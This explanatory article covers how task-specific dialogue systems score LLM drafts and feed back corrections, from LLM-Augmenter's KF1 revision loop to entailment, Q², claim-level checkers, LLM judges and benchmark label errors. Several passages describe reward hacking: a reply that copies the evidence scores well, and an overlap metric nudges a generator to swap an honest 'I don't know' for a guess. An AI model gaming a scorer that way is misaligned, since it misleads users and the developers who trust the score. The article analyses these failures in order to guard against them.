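# Utility functions that score LLM replies and write corrective feedback in task-specific dialogue systems

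## How a dialogue system scores and corrects its own replies

A task-specific dialogue system is a program that converses with users to do one kind of job, such as booking a table or answering an airline's customers. Many of these systems now write their replies with a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. LLMs write fluently even when they lack the facts, so some designers add a component that scores each draft reply before the user sees it. If the score is too low, the system sends the draft back to the model with a written correction and asks for another.

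In a dialogue system, a *utility function* is software that takes a draft reply and its context and returns a score, feedback text, or both. This use of the term comes from LLM-Augmenter, a system that Baolin Peng, Michel Galley and colleagues built at Microsoft Research in early 2023. Economists use the same term for a numerical ranking of outcomes.

### The Nirala exchange

A user planning a trip wants a moderately priced restaurant on the north side of town. The system suggests Golden Wok, the user turns it down, and the system offers The Nirala, which serves Indian food. Then the user asks whether the beer there is good value.

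To answer, the system fetches a few customer reviews and a question-and-answer entry confirming that the restaurant serves alcohol. One reviewer thought the drinks were well priced, another disliked the prices, and another mentioned a modest drinks menu with some affordable options. The language model, ChatGPT, gets all of this in its prompt, but its first draft apologizes for having no information on the value of the beer, only on the restaurant's location and price range. The system doesn't show the user this draft because, as Microsoft's *Check Your Facts and Try Again* (2024) explains, its Knowledge F1 (KF1) score fell below a threshold. KF1 measures the word overlap between a reply and the fetched text on a scale from 0 to 1. The system sends ChatGPT feedback that the response is inconsistent with the knowledge and prompts it to generate another. The second draft reports that some reviews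 call the drinks well priced while others call them overpriced and mediocre. This draft passes and goes to the user. The person who answered the same question for the dataset also reported that the reviews were split.

The *evidence* is the text or database records that the system gives the model as the basis for its reply, in this case the fetched reviews. ChatGPT is the *generator*, and each unsent draft is a *candidate reply*. The *evaluator* scores the drafts. Here it is a formula, KF1, but it can also be a program, a trained classifier, or an *LLM judge*, which is a language model prompted to score or compare replies. The corrective message sent to ChatGPT is *feedback text*. A *revision loop* is the cycle of drafting, scoring, giving feedback and redrafting, which repeats until the system accepts a reply or reaches a limit.

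None of the reviews in the example mentions beer. One reviewer called an unspecified "them" "overpriced and mediocre", and the second draft took that to mean the drinks, which may or may not be right. The first draft made hardly any claims about the restaurant, but it denied having information that was in the prompt. Low word overlap catches that fault, but it would also flag an honest "I don't know" when the reviews don't contain the answer. A reply that simply copied the reviews would score very well. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an evaluator's score rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not.

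### Groundedness and factuality

A model's fluent inventions are usually called *hallucinations*, but authors define the term differently. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how its use spread from text that departs from a given source to text that is wrong about the world. *HalluLens* (2025) argues for separating these meanings, using "hallucination" for inconsistency with the user's input or the model's training data and "factuality" for agreement with established world knowledge. For a dialogue system that has evidence, the useful distinction is between *groundedness* (whether the evidence supports everything the reply asserts) and *factuality* (whether the reply is true).

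A reply can be faithful to its source without being true, or the reverse. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a user who asks who holds an office when the passage names the previous holder. A reply that copies this name is faithful to the passage but out of date. If the reply names the new holder instead, it may be true, but the passage doesn't support it.

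Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, turn the distinction into two tests. Let *R* be the reference text and *c* any single claim in the reply, and write *R* ⊨ *c* when *R* gives sufficient evidence for *c*. A reply fails the test of groundedness (they call it faithfulness) if, for at least one claim,

*R* ⊭ *c*.

It fails the test of factual correctness if, for at least one claim,

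*R* ⊨ ¬*c*, or *c* is a specific, checkable claim and *c* is false.

A reference can fail to support a claim without contradicting it, so a correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference fails the test of groundedness but passes the test of factual correctness. The test of factual correctness also assumes that the reference is right, because it counts any contradiction of the reference as an error. If Huang's passage presents the old office-holder as the current one, an answer that correctly names the new one fails both tests.

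If The Nirala had cut its drink prices last week, the second draft would be just as well grounded in the reviews, but it would now mislead the user. The system couldn't detect this because it only has the reviews. For this practical reason, dialogue systems mostly measure groundedness rather than factuality. Valjakka and colleagues target factual correctness in open-ended question answering, but they accept that groundedness is often the intended target when a task supplies its own evidence.

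Commercial tools make the same substitution. Microsoft's documentation page *Groundedness detection* gives an example in which a customer-support chatbot quotes an interest rate of 5%, but the source lists 4.5% as of July 2024. Microsoft's checker flags the reply and can correct it to 4.5%. That correction is right only if someone has kept the source up to date, and Microsoft advises customers in finance to use the most recent sources they have.

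### The parts of LLM-Augmenter

LLM-Augmenter treats the language model as a black box, influencing it only through the prompt, without retraining it or looking inside it. Peng's team described the conversation as a Markov decision process, in which a system repeatedly observes a state, chooses an action, moves to a new state and collects rewards. The system stores the state in a *working memory*, which holds six items.

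| Item | In the Nirala exchange | What writes it | What reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q*, the query | Is the beer good value? | The user | Knowledge consolidator, prompt engine, utility module |
| *e*, the evidence | The reviews and the entry on alcohol | Knowledge consolidator | Prompt engine, utility module |
| *o*, the candidate replies | The apology, then the report of split reviews | The generator | Utility module |
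| *u*, the score | KF1 for each draft | Utility module | Policy |
| *f*, the feedback | Inconsistent with the knowledge, generate again | Utility module | Prompt engine |
| *h*, the history | The talk of Golden Wok and what followed | User and system, turn by turn | Knowledge consolidator, prompt engine, utility module |

The *policy* chooses the system's next action based on this memory. It can fetch evidence, ask the model for a candidate reply, or send the user a reply that has passed the check. A designer can write the policy as a set of rules or train it on conversations, and Peng's team did both. They trained a small neural network with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes a choice more likely when a high reward follows it. But ChatGPT was then in such demand that they could not query it often enough for training, so they trained the policy with a smaller model in its place and used a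 handwritten policy for their main results. They had no real users to supply a reward either, so they used KF1, which was also their test for sending a reply and a main measure of whether the system worked.

If the policy calls for evidence, the *knowledge consolidator* searches an outside source, such as the web or the business's own database. For the customer-service conversations, the team used BM25, an old and simple formula that ranks texts by the keywords they share with a query. Some questions also require the consolidator to combine evidence. In one of Microsoft's examples, a question about a player transfer involving the Los Angeles Galaxy football club in 2013, it links a table to a related passage and passes on both as an "evidence chain".

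The *prompt engine* then assembles the model's prompt. For restaurant questions, the prompt begins with an instruction to act as a travel-planning chatbot and to answer nicely and accurately from the snippets provided. The evidence comes next, followed by the conversation so far, ending with the user's latest question. On a second attempt, the engine adds the feedback.

The *utility module* scores the model's draft and writes the score to the working memory, along with a feedback message if one is needed. The policy then runs again on the updated memory. In the Nirala exchange, the steps were fetch, draft, score, redraft, score and send.

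### Kinds of utility function

Utility functions are task-specific because the qualities of a good reply depend on the task. An information service must support every reply with evidence, while a booking assistant should move the booking along and skip the small talk. LLM-Augmenter allows two kinds of scorer.

A *model-based* utility function is trained on human preferences or annotated logs of past conversations to rate a quality of the reply, such as fluency, informativeness or factuality. A *rule-based* utility function is a program or rule of thumb that tests whether the reply meets a particular requirement. KF1 with a cut-off needs no training, so it is closer to the rule-based kind, even though it is a proxy for factual support.

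The division draws partly on Sparrow, a dialogue agent from the AI company DeepMind. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes Sparrow's two scorers, a preference model that predicts which of several replies people would choose and a rule model that estimates the probability that Sparrow has broken a given rule in the conversation. Sparrow's rule model is a neural network trained on human ratings, whereas a rule-based function in LLM-Augmenter can be a few lines of ordinary code. Such code applies its rule the same way every time but can only test what a programmer can write down.

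A score by itself gives the generator no idea of what to change. LLM-Augmenter has a further function for that, which writes the feedback:

*f* = *Q*(*q*, *e*, *o*, *h*)

*Q* takes the query, the evidence, the candidate reply and the history, and returns a message in ordinary language. It can be a fixed template, like the one that produced the complaint about the beer apology, or a language model that criticises the particular draft. *Q* has only the information available to the system during the conversation, which doesn't include a correct answer. The same is true of the scorers when they run live.

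### Three uses of a score

People put automated scores to three quite different uses, and a scorer that does well in one of them may do badly in another.

One is to judge a finished system. A developer runs the system on a set of test conversations, scores the replies and reports an average. LLM judges have become a standard alternative to human graders for this work, according to *Becoming Experienced Judges* (2025). The test set often includes human answers to compare against, as with the Nirala question. Some of the evaluator's mistakes on single replies also cancel out in the average.

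A score can also train a model, which then learns to produce whatever the evaluator rewards. *AdsWorldEngine* (2026) describes an evaluator for a system that picks advertisements to show during a conversation. The evaluator measures the quality of the ads and supplies rewards for training, but the live service does not use its scores directly. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) adopts a classification of LLM judges that has categories for evaluating performance, enhancing models and constructing data, but none for making decisions about live replies.

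The revision loop decides whether to send a particular reply while the user waits. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) distinguishes several ways an evaluator can help at this point. It can pick the best of several complete candidates, guide the generator step by step as it writes, or write a critique that the generator uses to revise its reply. Sparrow uses the first method, drafting four replies without evidence and four from search results, scoring all eight, and showing the user the one with the highest score. LLM-Augmenter uses critiques to revise its replies.

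Sparrow's developers used their preference and rule models both to pick among eight drafts and as rewards in training. They note that picking among drafts takes a lot of computation for every reply, while training takes a lot once and adds none when the system replies.

Scoring a live reply is harder than scoring a test set. There is no human answer to compare it with, and a single wrong score either lets a bad reply through or sends a good one back for a needless redraft. The user is also waiting. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) measured about 5.2 million chatbot replies in a public log called WildChat and found that the median reply took 6 seconds, with one in twenty taking 43 seconds or more. A full second draft could roughly double the wait. Peng's team acknowledged this problem, since their system often queried ChatGPT twice for a single response. They suggested showing the first draft as the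 model writes it and then telling the user that a more accurate reply is available, which an impatient user could ignore.

The need for speed also limits what the evaluator can report. Microsoft's groundedness checker has a fast mode, which only labels a reply grounded or ungrounded, and a slower mode, which also explains which segments lack support and why. Microsoft recommends the fast mode for real-time applications and the slower one for development and debugging. A revision loop would benefit from both the speed of the first and the explanations of the second, which it needs for feedback messages.

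### From replies to actions

LLM-Augmenter used the ChatGPT of early 2023 to generate replies. Feedback raised that model's KF1, but the size of the gain is a weak guide to how revision affects the much stronger models of late 2026. The design is less dated. AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*, a guide for Amazon's cloud customers, recommends nearly the same loop for checking replies against a company's rules. The application validates the reply, puts any findings into a rewriting prompt, and validates the new version, repeating this up to a fixed limit, typically two to five rounds.

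Developers also use this loop in *agents*, systems in which a language model acts through other software, for example to change a flight booking. Ray and Goyal (2026) observe in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* that agents often retry after an external validator rejects a candidate. In customer service, *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) places a verifier between the agent and the company's systems. The verifier reads the conversation and the company's policy, then either allows a pending change or blocks it and returns a message of one to three sentences that names the missing step, such as the customer's confirmation of the booking.

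## Scoring whether a reply is supported by the evidence

The simplest test of groundedness counts the words a reply shares with its evidence. It needs no training and takes almost no time, but it can pass false replies and fail true ones. Methods that compare meanings are more accurate but take more computation. As of late 2026, the best checkers still misjudge roughly one claim in five on a leading public benchmark.

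### Knowledge F1

Suppose a reply has *n* words, the evidence has *m*, and they share *k*. *Precision* is *k/n*, the share of the reply's words that also occur in the evidence. *Recall* is *k/m*, the share of the evidence's words that also occur in the reply.

*P* = *k*/*n*  *R* = *k*/*m*

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that is low whenever either of them is low:

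F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) = 2*k*/(*n* + *m*)

KF1 is this number when the second text is the knowledge behind the reply.

For example, a hotel's dialogue system might have the sentence "breakfast is free for guests" as its evidence and accept any reply that scores at least 0.5.

| Reply | True? | Words | Shared | Precision | Recall | KF1 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breakfast is not free for guests | No | 6 | 5 | 5/6 | 5/5 | 10/11 = 0.91 | Accepted |
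| you will not pay for your morning meal | Yes | 8 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/5 | 2/13 = 0.15 | Rejected |

The false reply only adds the word "not" to the evidence, and the formula gives "not" no more weight than any other word. The true reply shares only the word "for" with the evidence, so any threshold low enough to accept it also accepts the false reply.

The score also depends on how long the reply is relative to the evidence. If every word of a reply comes from the evidence, then *k* = *n* and the score is 2*n*/(*n* + *m*). To reach 0.5, such a reply must be at least a third as long as the evidence. A 20-word answer copied from 100 words of reviews scores only 40/120, or 0.33.

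Replies written by people would often fail such a test. *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021) applied KF1 to Wizard of Wikipedia, a set of conversations in which one person informs the other using Wikipedia passages. The human replies averaged 0.36 against the passages their writers had used. In a set of conversations about films, the human average was 0.05. A threshold that is reasonable for one task can therefore be unreasonable for another.

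They also tried Rare F1, which ignores common words and compares the reply with a human's. Ignoring common words would stop "for" from earning credit in the breakfast example. But "not" is also common, so the false reply would probably match the evidence perfectly.

### Which text counts as the evidence

Shuster and colleagues measured how much the model's reply overlapped with the passage a person had used to write the reply in the dataset, so KF1 tests both searching and writing. If the search returns the wrong passage and the model repeats it faithfully, the score is rightly low.

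In one comparison, KF1 matched expert readers' judgments better than ordinary word overlap did. When Shuster and colleagues gave one of their models 25 retrieved documents instead of 5, its replies shared more words with the human replies, but KF1 fell. Expert readers judged 100 replies from each version and found false content in 21.5% of the replies with 25 documents, up from 17.0% with 5.

A live system has no human-chosen passage to compare a reply with, so LLM-Augmenter's utility function applied the same formula to whatever text the system had retrieved. Microsoft still used the human-chosen passage to report final results. A high utility score shows only that the reply resembles the retrieved text, so it no longer checks whether the search found the right text.

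Suppose a guest asks about breakfast at one hotel and the search returns the entry for another, where breakfast costs extra. A reply that repeats the wrong entry scores well, so the system sends it to the guest. If the model instead gives the right answer, perhaps because the guest mentioned it earlier, the reply scores poorly. The system then sends the model feedback that its answer is inconsistent with the retrieved entry, and the redraft may well adopt the other hotel's terms. Any checker that is given only the retrieved text can make this mistake, however well it interprets language.

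Search errors can be common. In Microsoft's customer-service test, LLM-Augmenter scored 34.1% on KF1 with the five snippets its keyword search had found and 45.6% with the passages that people had used. Neither run included feedback, so the difference comes from the evidence.

### Copied errors and honest ignorance

Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021) built BEGIN, a benchmark that tests how well automatic metrics recognise supported replies (*Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*). They trained four dialogue models on each of three collections of conversations and gathered 12,288 replies. Three annotators labelled each reply as fully supported, partly or wholly unsupported, or generic, such as "I don't know about that". By majority vote, about 70% were unsupported, 24% supported and 6% generic.

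The team then tested eight metrics. Three count shared words or phrases, three use neural networks to measure similarity, and two rely on question answering and textual entailment. Supported replies tended to score higher, but the ranges overlapped heavily. On average, unsupported replies with long copied passages scored higher than supported paraphrases.

A model can combine details from the evidence into a false reply. In one case, the evidence included some facts about *Pokémon* and the fact that Ringo Starr and George Carlin had narrated *Thomas the Tank Engine*. The model replied that Starr had created *Pokémon* and Carlin had directed it.

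Generic replies had lower median scores than unsupported ones on the word-overlap and similarity metrics. A revision loop needs the opposite ranking, because an honest "I don't know" usually does less harm than a made-up answer. A loop that relies on such a metric will lead the generator to replace "I don't know" with a guess.

Dziri and colleagues also trained classifiers to sort replies into the three classes. None scored above 46% F1, averaged over the classes, while individual annotators matched the majority label with over 95% precision. Wizard of Wikipedia supplies an average of 27 words of evidence per reply, and the other two collections supply 215 and 271. The metrics did worse on the longer evidence, giving supported and unsupported replies nearly identical scores.

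These findings concern older metrics and replies from models such as GPT-2, which were much weaker than today's. But newer checkers can still be misled by words shared with the evidence. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) analyzed a newer checker's reasoning on LLM-AggreFact, a large collection of fact-checking datasets, and found that this was the most common kind of error, affecting 5.3% of examples. Failure to combine separate pieces of evidence was next, at 4.6%.

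### Textual entailment

A text *entails* a sentence if someone who accepts the text should also accept the sentence. Researchers train classifiers on pairs of texts that people have labelled as entailment, contradiction or neither. To check a reply, a system gives the classifier the evidence and the reply, then uses the probability of entailment as the score. A good classifier should reject "breakfast is not free for guests" and accept the sentence about the morning meal, as long as it interprets "you" as a guest.

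One verdict on a whole reply can miss a single wrong detail. SummaC, a method that researchers developed for checking summaries, splits both texts into sentences and tests every pair. If the evidence has sentences *e*ᵢ and the reply has *J* sentences *r*ⱼ, its simpler version computes

score = (1/*J*) Σⱼ maxᵢ *p*(*e*ᵢ entails *r*ⱼ)

SummaC gives each reply sentence the score of the evidence sentence that supports it best, then averages these scores. A reply with four sound sentences and one false one can still score 0.8. Taking the lowest score instead would expose the false sentence, but it would also reject more good replies. A reply sentence that combines facts from two places in the evidence may score low because no single evidence sentence supports all of it.

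Splitting also requires more computation, since ten evidence sentences and four reply sentences make 40 pairs. However, each pair is short, and a small classifier can process many at once.

Dialogue poses a further problem because people mix facts with remarks about themselves. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of methods for checking text against a source, cites a reply that opens with "I've never heard of stamps" and then correctly defines philately. Both entailment methods can reject such replies because the evidence doesn't support the personal remark. Of the 62 dialogue replies in the paper's error analysis, 10 had this problem.

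### Questions and answers

Honovich, Choshen and colleagues (2021) designed *Q²* for dialogue. It turns a reply into questions and checks whether the evidence gives the same answers. For the reply "coffee is very acidic", it works as follows.

1. A language-processing program marks the names and noun phrases in the reply, here "coffee".
2. A model writes a question that the marked phrase answers, such as "What is very acidic?"
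3. A question-answering model tries the question on the reply itself. If it doesn't return "coffee", Q² discards the question.
4. The same model looks for an answer in the evidence, and can report that there is none.
5. Identical answers score 1 and a missing answer scores 0. For other pairs, an entailment classifier decides, so that "LA" can match "Los Angeles". If it finds neither entailment nor contradiction, word overlap between the answers sets the score.
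6. Q² averages the scores over all the questions.

The designers labelled 1,088 replies from two dialogue systems and tested Q² on them. With an arbitrary threshold of 0.5, it classified 77.3% correctly, compared with 65.3% for an entailment classifier applied to the whole reply. Questions that the evidence didn't answer were a strong sign of inconsistency. For one of the systems, they made up 55% of the questions from inconsistent replies, but only 15% of those from consistent replies.

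Q² runs three neural models and considers up to five questions for each phrase, which makes it slow for a live conversation. It can also miss the error in the breakfast example, because the wrong word, "not", is outside both noun phrases. The question "What is not free for guests?" exposes the error only if the question-answering model reports that the evidence has no answer. If the model returns "breakfast" instead, the false reply gets the highest score.

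To avoid checking opinions, Q² also drops questions that have "I" or "you" as the subject or contain "my" or "your". This makes sense for casual chat, but customer-service replies often use these words to state facts, such as "you can check in at three" or "your room includes breakfast". If no question survives, Honovich and colleagues fall back on the entailment classifier.

*TRUE* compared these methods on three sets of dialogue replies, using a larger model to run Q². The figures below are AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen supported reply scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one, where guessing gives 50%.

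| Dialogue replies | Word overlap | Entailment, whole reply | Entailment, sentence pairs | Q² | Average of the last three methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of BEGIN | 86.4 | 82.6 | 82.0 | 79.7 | 86.2 |
| Replies labelled for Q² | 65.9 | 72.7 | 77.4 | 80.9 | 82.8 |
| DialFact | 72.3 | 77.7 | 84.1 | 86.1 | 90.4 |

Word overlap beat each of the other methods on the early version of BEGIN, where supported replies happened to share far more words with the evidence than unsupported ones. A developer who tested only on that set might have concluded that KF1 was enough. Averaging the three meaning-based scores was the safest choice, which suggests the methods make different mistakes. All three meaning-based methods got worse when the evidence exceeded about 200 words, although whole-reply entailment and Q² still had AUCs above 82.5% on evidence longer than 500 words.

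### Checking claim by claim

Language models have made it practical to split a reply into separate factual claims and check each one. The score can be the share of claims that are supported, or the system can require every claim to pass. The failed claims are also useful for writing feedback.

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to conversations in which a language model played a user asking about law, medicine or research. One model extracted claims and the sources cited for them. Another planned up to five rounds of web searches per claim, stopping when it judged that it had enough evidence. The system fetched the full documents and selected the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. A judge then decided whether the cited source existed and whether it supported the claim.

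Two postgraduate students labelled more than 120 claims from ten replies, which took about ten hours. They agreed on 92.5% of the decisions about support. The automatic judge agreed with their consensus on 87.9%, compared with 81.8% for an older checker that read only search-result snippets. The sample is small, but the comparison suggests that reading the full source helps.

A restaurant system already has its evidence, so it can skip the web searches, but it still has to extract the claims and check them. Ten of Fan and colleagues' replies produced about a dozen claims each. Checking each claim separately would take about a dozen calls to the judge per reply.

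Extraction can also remove the context needed to understand a claim. If a guest asks whether the hotel has parking and the assistant replies "Yes, and it's free", the checker can't verify "it's free" unless it is clear that "it" means the parking. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected statements from 14 fact-checking datasets and discarded about 42% because a language model, shown only the statement, judged it ambiguous or impossible to verify. One was "This is not considered overpopulation." In a dialogue system, the extractor therefore has to rewrite each claim so that it stands alone, and a mistake in the rewriting can make the checker test something the assistant never claimed.

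The checker can instead read the whole conversation. *TEA-Bench* (2026), a test of emotional-support assistants that can use software tools, does this after every assistant turn. Its judge decides whether the latest reply contains factual content or concrete advice. If so, it splits that content into small units and looks for each one in the user's earlier messages or the tools' results. The judge ignores sympathy and generic coping suggestions, so it has less trouble with personal remarks than an entailment classifier does.

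Earlier turns can also contain the assistant's own mistakes. If the assistant invents a free breakfast in its second reply and mentions it again in its fifth, a judge that accepts the whole conversation as evidence will score the fifth reply as supported. *TEA-Bench* avoids this by counting only the user's statements and the tools' results as evidence. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), the judge instead has to find the earliest turn that contains an error and mark later errors that follow from it as propagated.

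Replies are harder to check when customer reviews conflict, as they do about The Nirala's drinks prices. SummaC's formula scores a claim by the evidence that best supports it, so it would accept both "the drinks are good value" and "the drinks are overpriced". The best reply reports that reviewers disagree, but no single review states this, so a checker has to find both opinions. It also has to count the opinions to verify a claim like "most guests liked the drinks".

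A designer can at least instruct the extractor to keep the attribution, so that the claim becomes "some reviewers found the drinks overpriced". A checker can then verify the claim without deciding which reviewers are right.

### LLM judges and their rubrics

An LLM judge can check a whole reply in one call. The prompt contains the conversation, the evidence, the reply and a *rubric*, which defines each score. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) includes a typical rubric for groundedness, with a scale from 1 for "ungrounded" to 5 for "fully grounded". The judge must be able to trace all the information in the reply to the evidence, "either through direct mention or reasonable inference", but the judge decides how much inference is reasonable.

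Some rubrics use "groundedness" for a much weaker test than whether the evidence supports the reply. In a prompt reproduced in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), a reply to a knowledge-based conversation counts as grounded if it uses the given fact. A hotel assistant given the fact that breakfast is free could mention it, invent a swimming pool and still pass. Scores on this test shouldn't be compared with scores on the stricter one.

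Judges can also accept replies that get details wrong. *Frame of Reference* (2026) describes a judge that compared answers about a shared scene with the correct ones. It agreed with people on 36 of 40 examples, but it sometimes accepted a "red bottle" when the right answer was a blue one. A similar error in a booking system would be accepting a reply that names the right restaurant but the wrong time.

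*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) gives a more direct test on a chatbot that answers students' questions about policy. GPT-5.4 and human raters scored its replies for groundedness from 0 to 2, and GPT-5.4 was given the same retrieved text as the chatbot. The average scores were almost identical, at 1.67 for GPT-5.4 and 1.63 for the human raters. But they agreed much less on individual replies, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.40, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This matters for a revision loop because it acts on individual replies.

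### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

LLM-AggreFact contains 29,320 test claims from 11 datasets, and each claim has a source text and a human label. Checkers tested on this collection are still misled by words that a claim shares with its source. The leaderboard uses *balanced accuracy*, which averages the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, so random guessing scores about 50%.

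*HalluGuard* (2025) lists 77.6% for Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose open-weight model. By November 2026, the best published average was 79.5%, from the 27-billion-parameter nimble-v4-max. A 9-billion-parameter version scored 77.8%. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, also reached 79.5% by combining the answers of three models. They sell the system, but froze it before the test and released its prediction for every claim.

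Few of these claims come from a chatbot's replies. The closest match is RAGTruth, which contains answers and summaries that language models wrote from supplied texts. On RAGTruth, GauntletScore accepted 85% of the supported claims and caught 91% of the unsupported ones. It caught 58% of the unsupported claims in summaries of media interviews and 73% in summaries of meetings.

GauntletScore was still less accurate with longer sources, scoring 81.0% with sources under 200 words and 77.4% with sources of 800 words or more. The accuracy of one of its component models alone fell further, from 80.2% to 74.7%. Hobbs and Hinson found that checking a long summary one sentence at a time helped isolate a wrong detail, but the strictness of this check also led their system to reject fair paraphrases. A simple rule that compared the numbers in a claim with those in its source caught 29 unsupported claims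 but also rejected 107 supported ones.

The more claims a reply contains, the more likely a checker is to wrongly reject at least one of them. Averaged over the datasets, GauntletScore wrongly rejected 18.1% of supported claims. If its errors were independent, it would wrongly reject at least one claim in 63% of fully supported five-claim replies (1 − 0.819⁵ = 0.63). The true figure is probably lower because real errors tend to cluster, but a system that requires every claim to pass still needs a much better checker than one might expect from the leaderboard average.

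*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared a general-purpose LLM judge with *decision models* on 2,675 whole replies from RAGTruth. Decision models choose among fixed answers and return a probability for each instead of writing text. The three best evaluators had almost the same balanced accuracy but made very different errors.

| Evaluator | Balanced accuracy | Ungrounded replies missed | Grounded replies flagged | Cost for all replies | Average time per reply |
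|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider | 82.7% | 31.5% | 3.2% | $0.09 | 0.34 s |
| Jev | 82.5% | 20.6% | 14.4% | $0.22 | 0.28 s |
| GPT-6 Sol, an LLM judge | 82.7% | 5.9% | 28.8% | $10.97 | 2.00 s |

Most replies in a live system are probably grounded, so false alarms matter more. Hobbs and Hinson cite a leaderboard on which the newest models from four leading companies added unsupported content to between 6.5% and 19.2% of their summaries. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 replies are ungrounded. At the error rates above, GPT-6 Sol would send back 94 of them for redrafting, along with 259 good replies. Decider would send back about 69, along with 29 good ones. A pharmacy might accept the extra redrafts in order to catch more ungrounded replies, but a restaurant probably wouldn't.

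A designer can adjust this balance by changing the probability at which a decision model flags a reply. But Liu and colleagues found that these models were overconfident and their probabilities separated right decisions from wrong ones only moderately well, so the threshold needs testing on the system's own conversations.

Whole replies also seem harder to judge than single claims. On RAGTruth claims in LLM-AggreFact, versions of Decider, Jev and another decision model, Clef, scored 89.0%, 87.0% and 87.3%. On whole RAGTruth replies, Liu and colleagues reported 82.7%, 82.5% and 68.2% for the three models, in the same order. The prompts differed, and the model versions may have too, so splitting replies into claims may not explain all of the gap.

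*Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that DeBERTa, a small classifier trained to detect hallucinations, achieved an F1 of 0.97 on answers to questions but only 0.82 on dialogue, where replies are shorter and leave more unsaid. Removing the evidence lowered the dialogue score only to 0.79, so the classifier was evidently getting most of its score from clues in the conversation and the reply. Such a detector may work on similar test data, but it can't be relied on to notice when a reply gives a restaurant's old opening hours and the evidence lists new ones.

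Many booking systems take their evidence from software tools, such as a database that returns a list of free tables. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of replies based on tool results. Some replies contradict a result or add unsupported details. Others claim or offer actions that no available tool can perform, such as booking a table without a booking tool. Detectors trained only on ordinary documents did poorly on these replies, but training on tool conversations closed much of the gap.

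A detector can also easily learn the wrong cues from a dataset. In an early version of this one, 99% of the examples with an impossible action ended with a sentence beginning "Would you like", so a detector could have flagged them by that phrase without checking the tools. Ivanov and colleagues rewrote these endings and added similar offers to correct replies, along with the tools needed to carry them out.

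### Errors in the benchmark labels

Some apparent evaluator errors are actually mistakes by the people who labelled the data. *TRUE* re-examined 80 examples that its three best methods had all got wrong and found that 35 had incorrect labels, compared with 10 in a random sample of 100.

Seo and colleagues looked for labelling errors in 1,749 examples, most of them from the datasets in LLM-AggreFact. They ran four language models as checkers, then used other models as judges to pick out cases where a checker disagreed with the label and its reasoning was sound. People inspected the 344 examples this produced and judged 117 mislabelled and 159 ambiguous, or 6.7% and 9.1% of the full set.

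Many of the ambiguous cases depended on what a reader may infer. In one, the source called a football team "United" and the claim called it the "Red Devils". A reader who doesn't know that both names refer to Manchester United might reject the claim. Other cases depended on whether it is acceptable to round 1,000.3 to 1,000.

Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the ranking. MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for fact-checking, fell from second place to fifth among nine checkers, although its F1 rose from 73.4% to 81.2%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose model, stayed first, and its F1 rose from 76.0% to 86.0%. MiniCheck did worst on claims that required several steps of reasoning. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt improved nearly all the general-purpose models.

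In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in news summaries. They reviewed cases in which GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with each other but not with the human label. Two reviewers agreed with the models in 15 of 21 cases from one dataset and 55 of 63 from the other.

These reviews may overrate the models. In the study by Atasoy and colleagues, both reviewers were on the research team and saw the models' explanations, which could have swayed them. In both studies, people checked only cases where a model had disagreed with the label, so they would have missed any error that the models and the original annotators shared.

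Small differences on the leaderboard deserve little weight. GauntletScore's largest advantage came from AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries with only 57 unsupported claims in the test. Seo and colleagues drew 47 claims labelled unsupported from the same collection, and 21 unsupported claims remained after they corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous cases.

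## Scoring fluency and usefulness, and combining the scores

A grounded reply can still read badly or fail to help. The hotel's records support "breakfast is free for guests", but the sentence doesn't help a guest who asked about parking. Designers therefore also score fluency and usefulness, and need a way to combine the scores into one decision about the draft. In English, the fluency score now rarely changes that decision. Usefulness matters more but is harder to score, because much of it depends on what happens after the user reads the reply.

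### Fluency

*Perplexity* measures how improbable a text is under a language model. For a reply of *T* tokens (words or parts of words), it is

PPL = exp(−(1/*T*) Σₜ log *p*(*w*ₜ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ₋₁))

Text with lower perplexity is more probable, which *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) treats as a weak proxy for fluency. If every token has a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2. If one token of a four-token reply is instead a restaurant's name with a probability of 1/1000, the perplexity rises to 9.5. In a twelve-token reply, the same name raises it only to 3.4. Perplexity therefore penalizes a rare name more heavily in a short reply, even if the name is what the user asked for.

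Perplexity can favor dull text. Among the generated passages in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a passage made of repetitions and one with very simple wording had the lowest perplexities, while a well-formed passage that used the word "carrot" in an unusual way had the highest. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) proposes correcting for this by dividing the square of Dist₂ by the logarithm of the perplexity. Dist₂ measures the variety of two-word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1, so a repetitive text scores poorly however low its perplexity.

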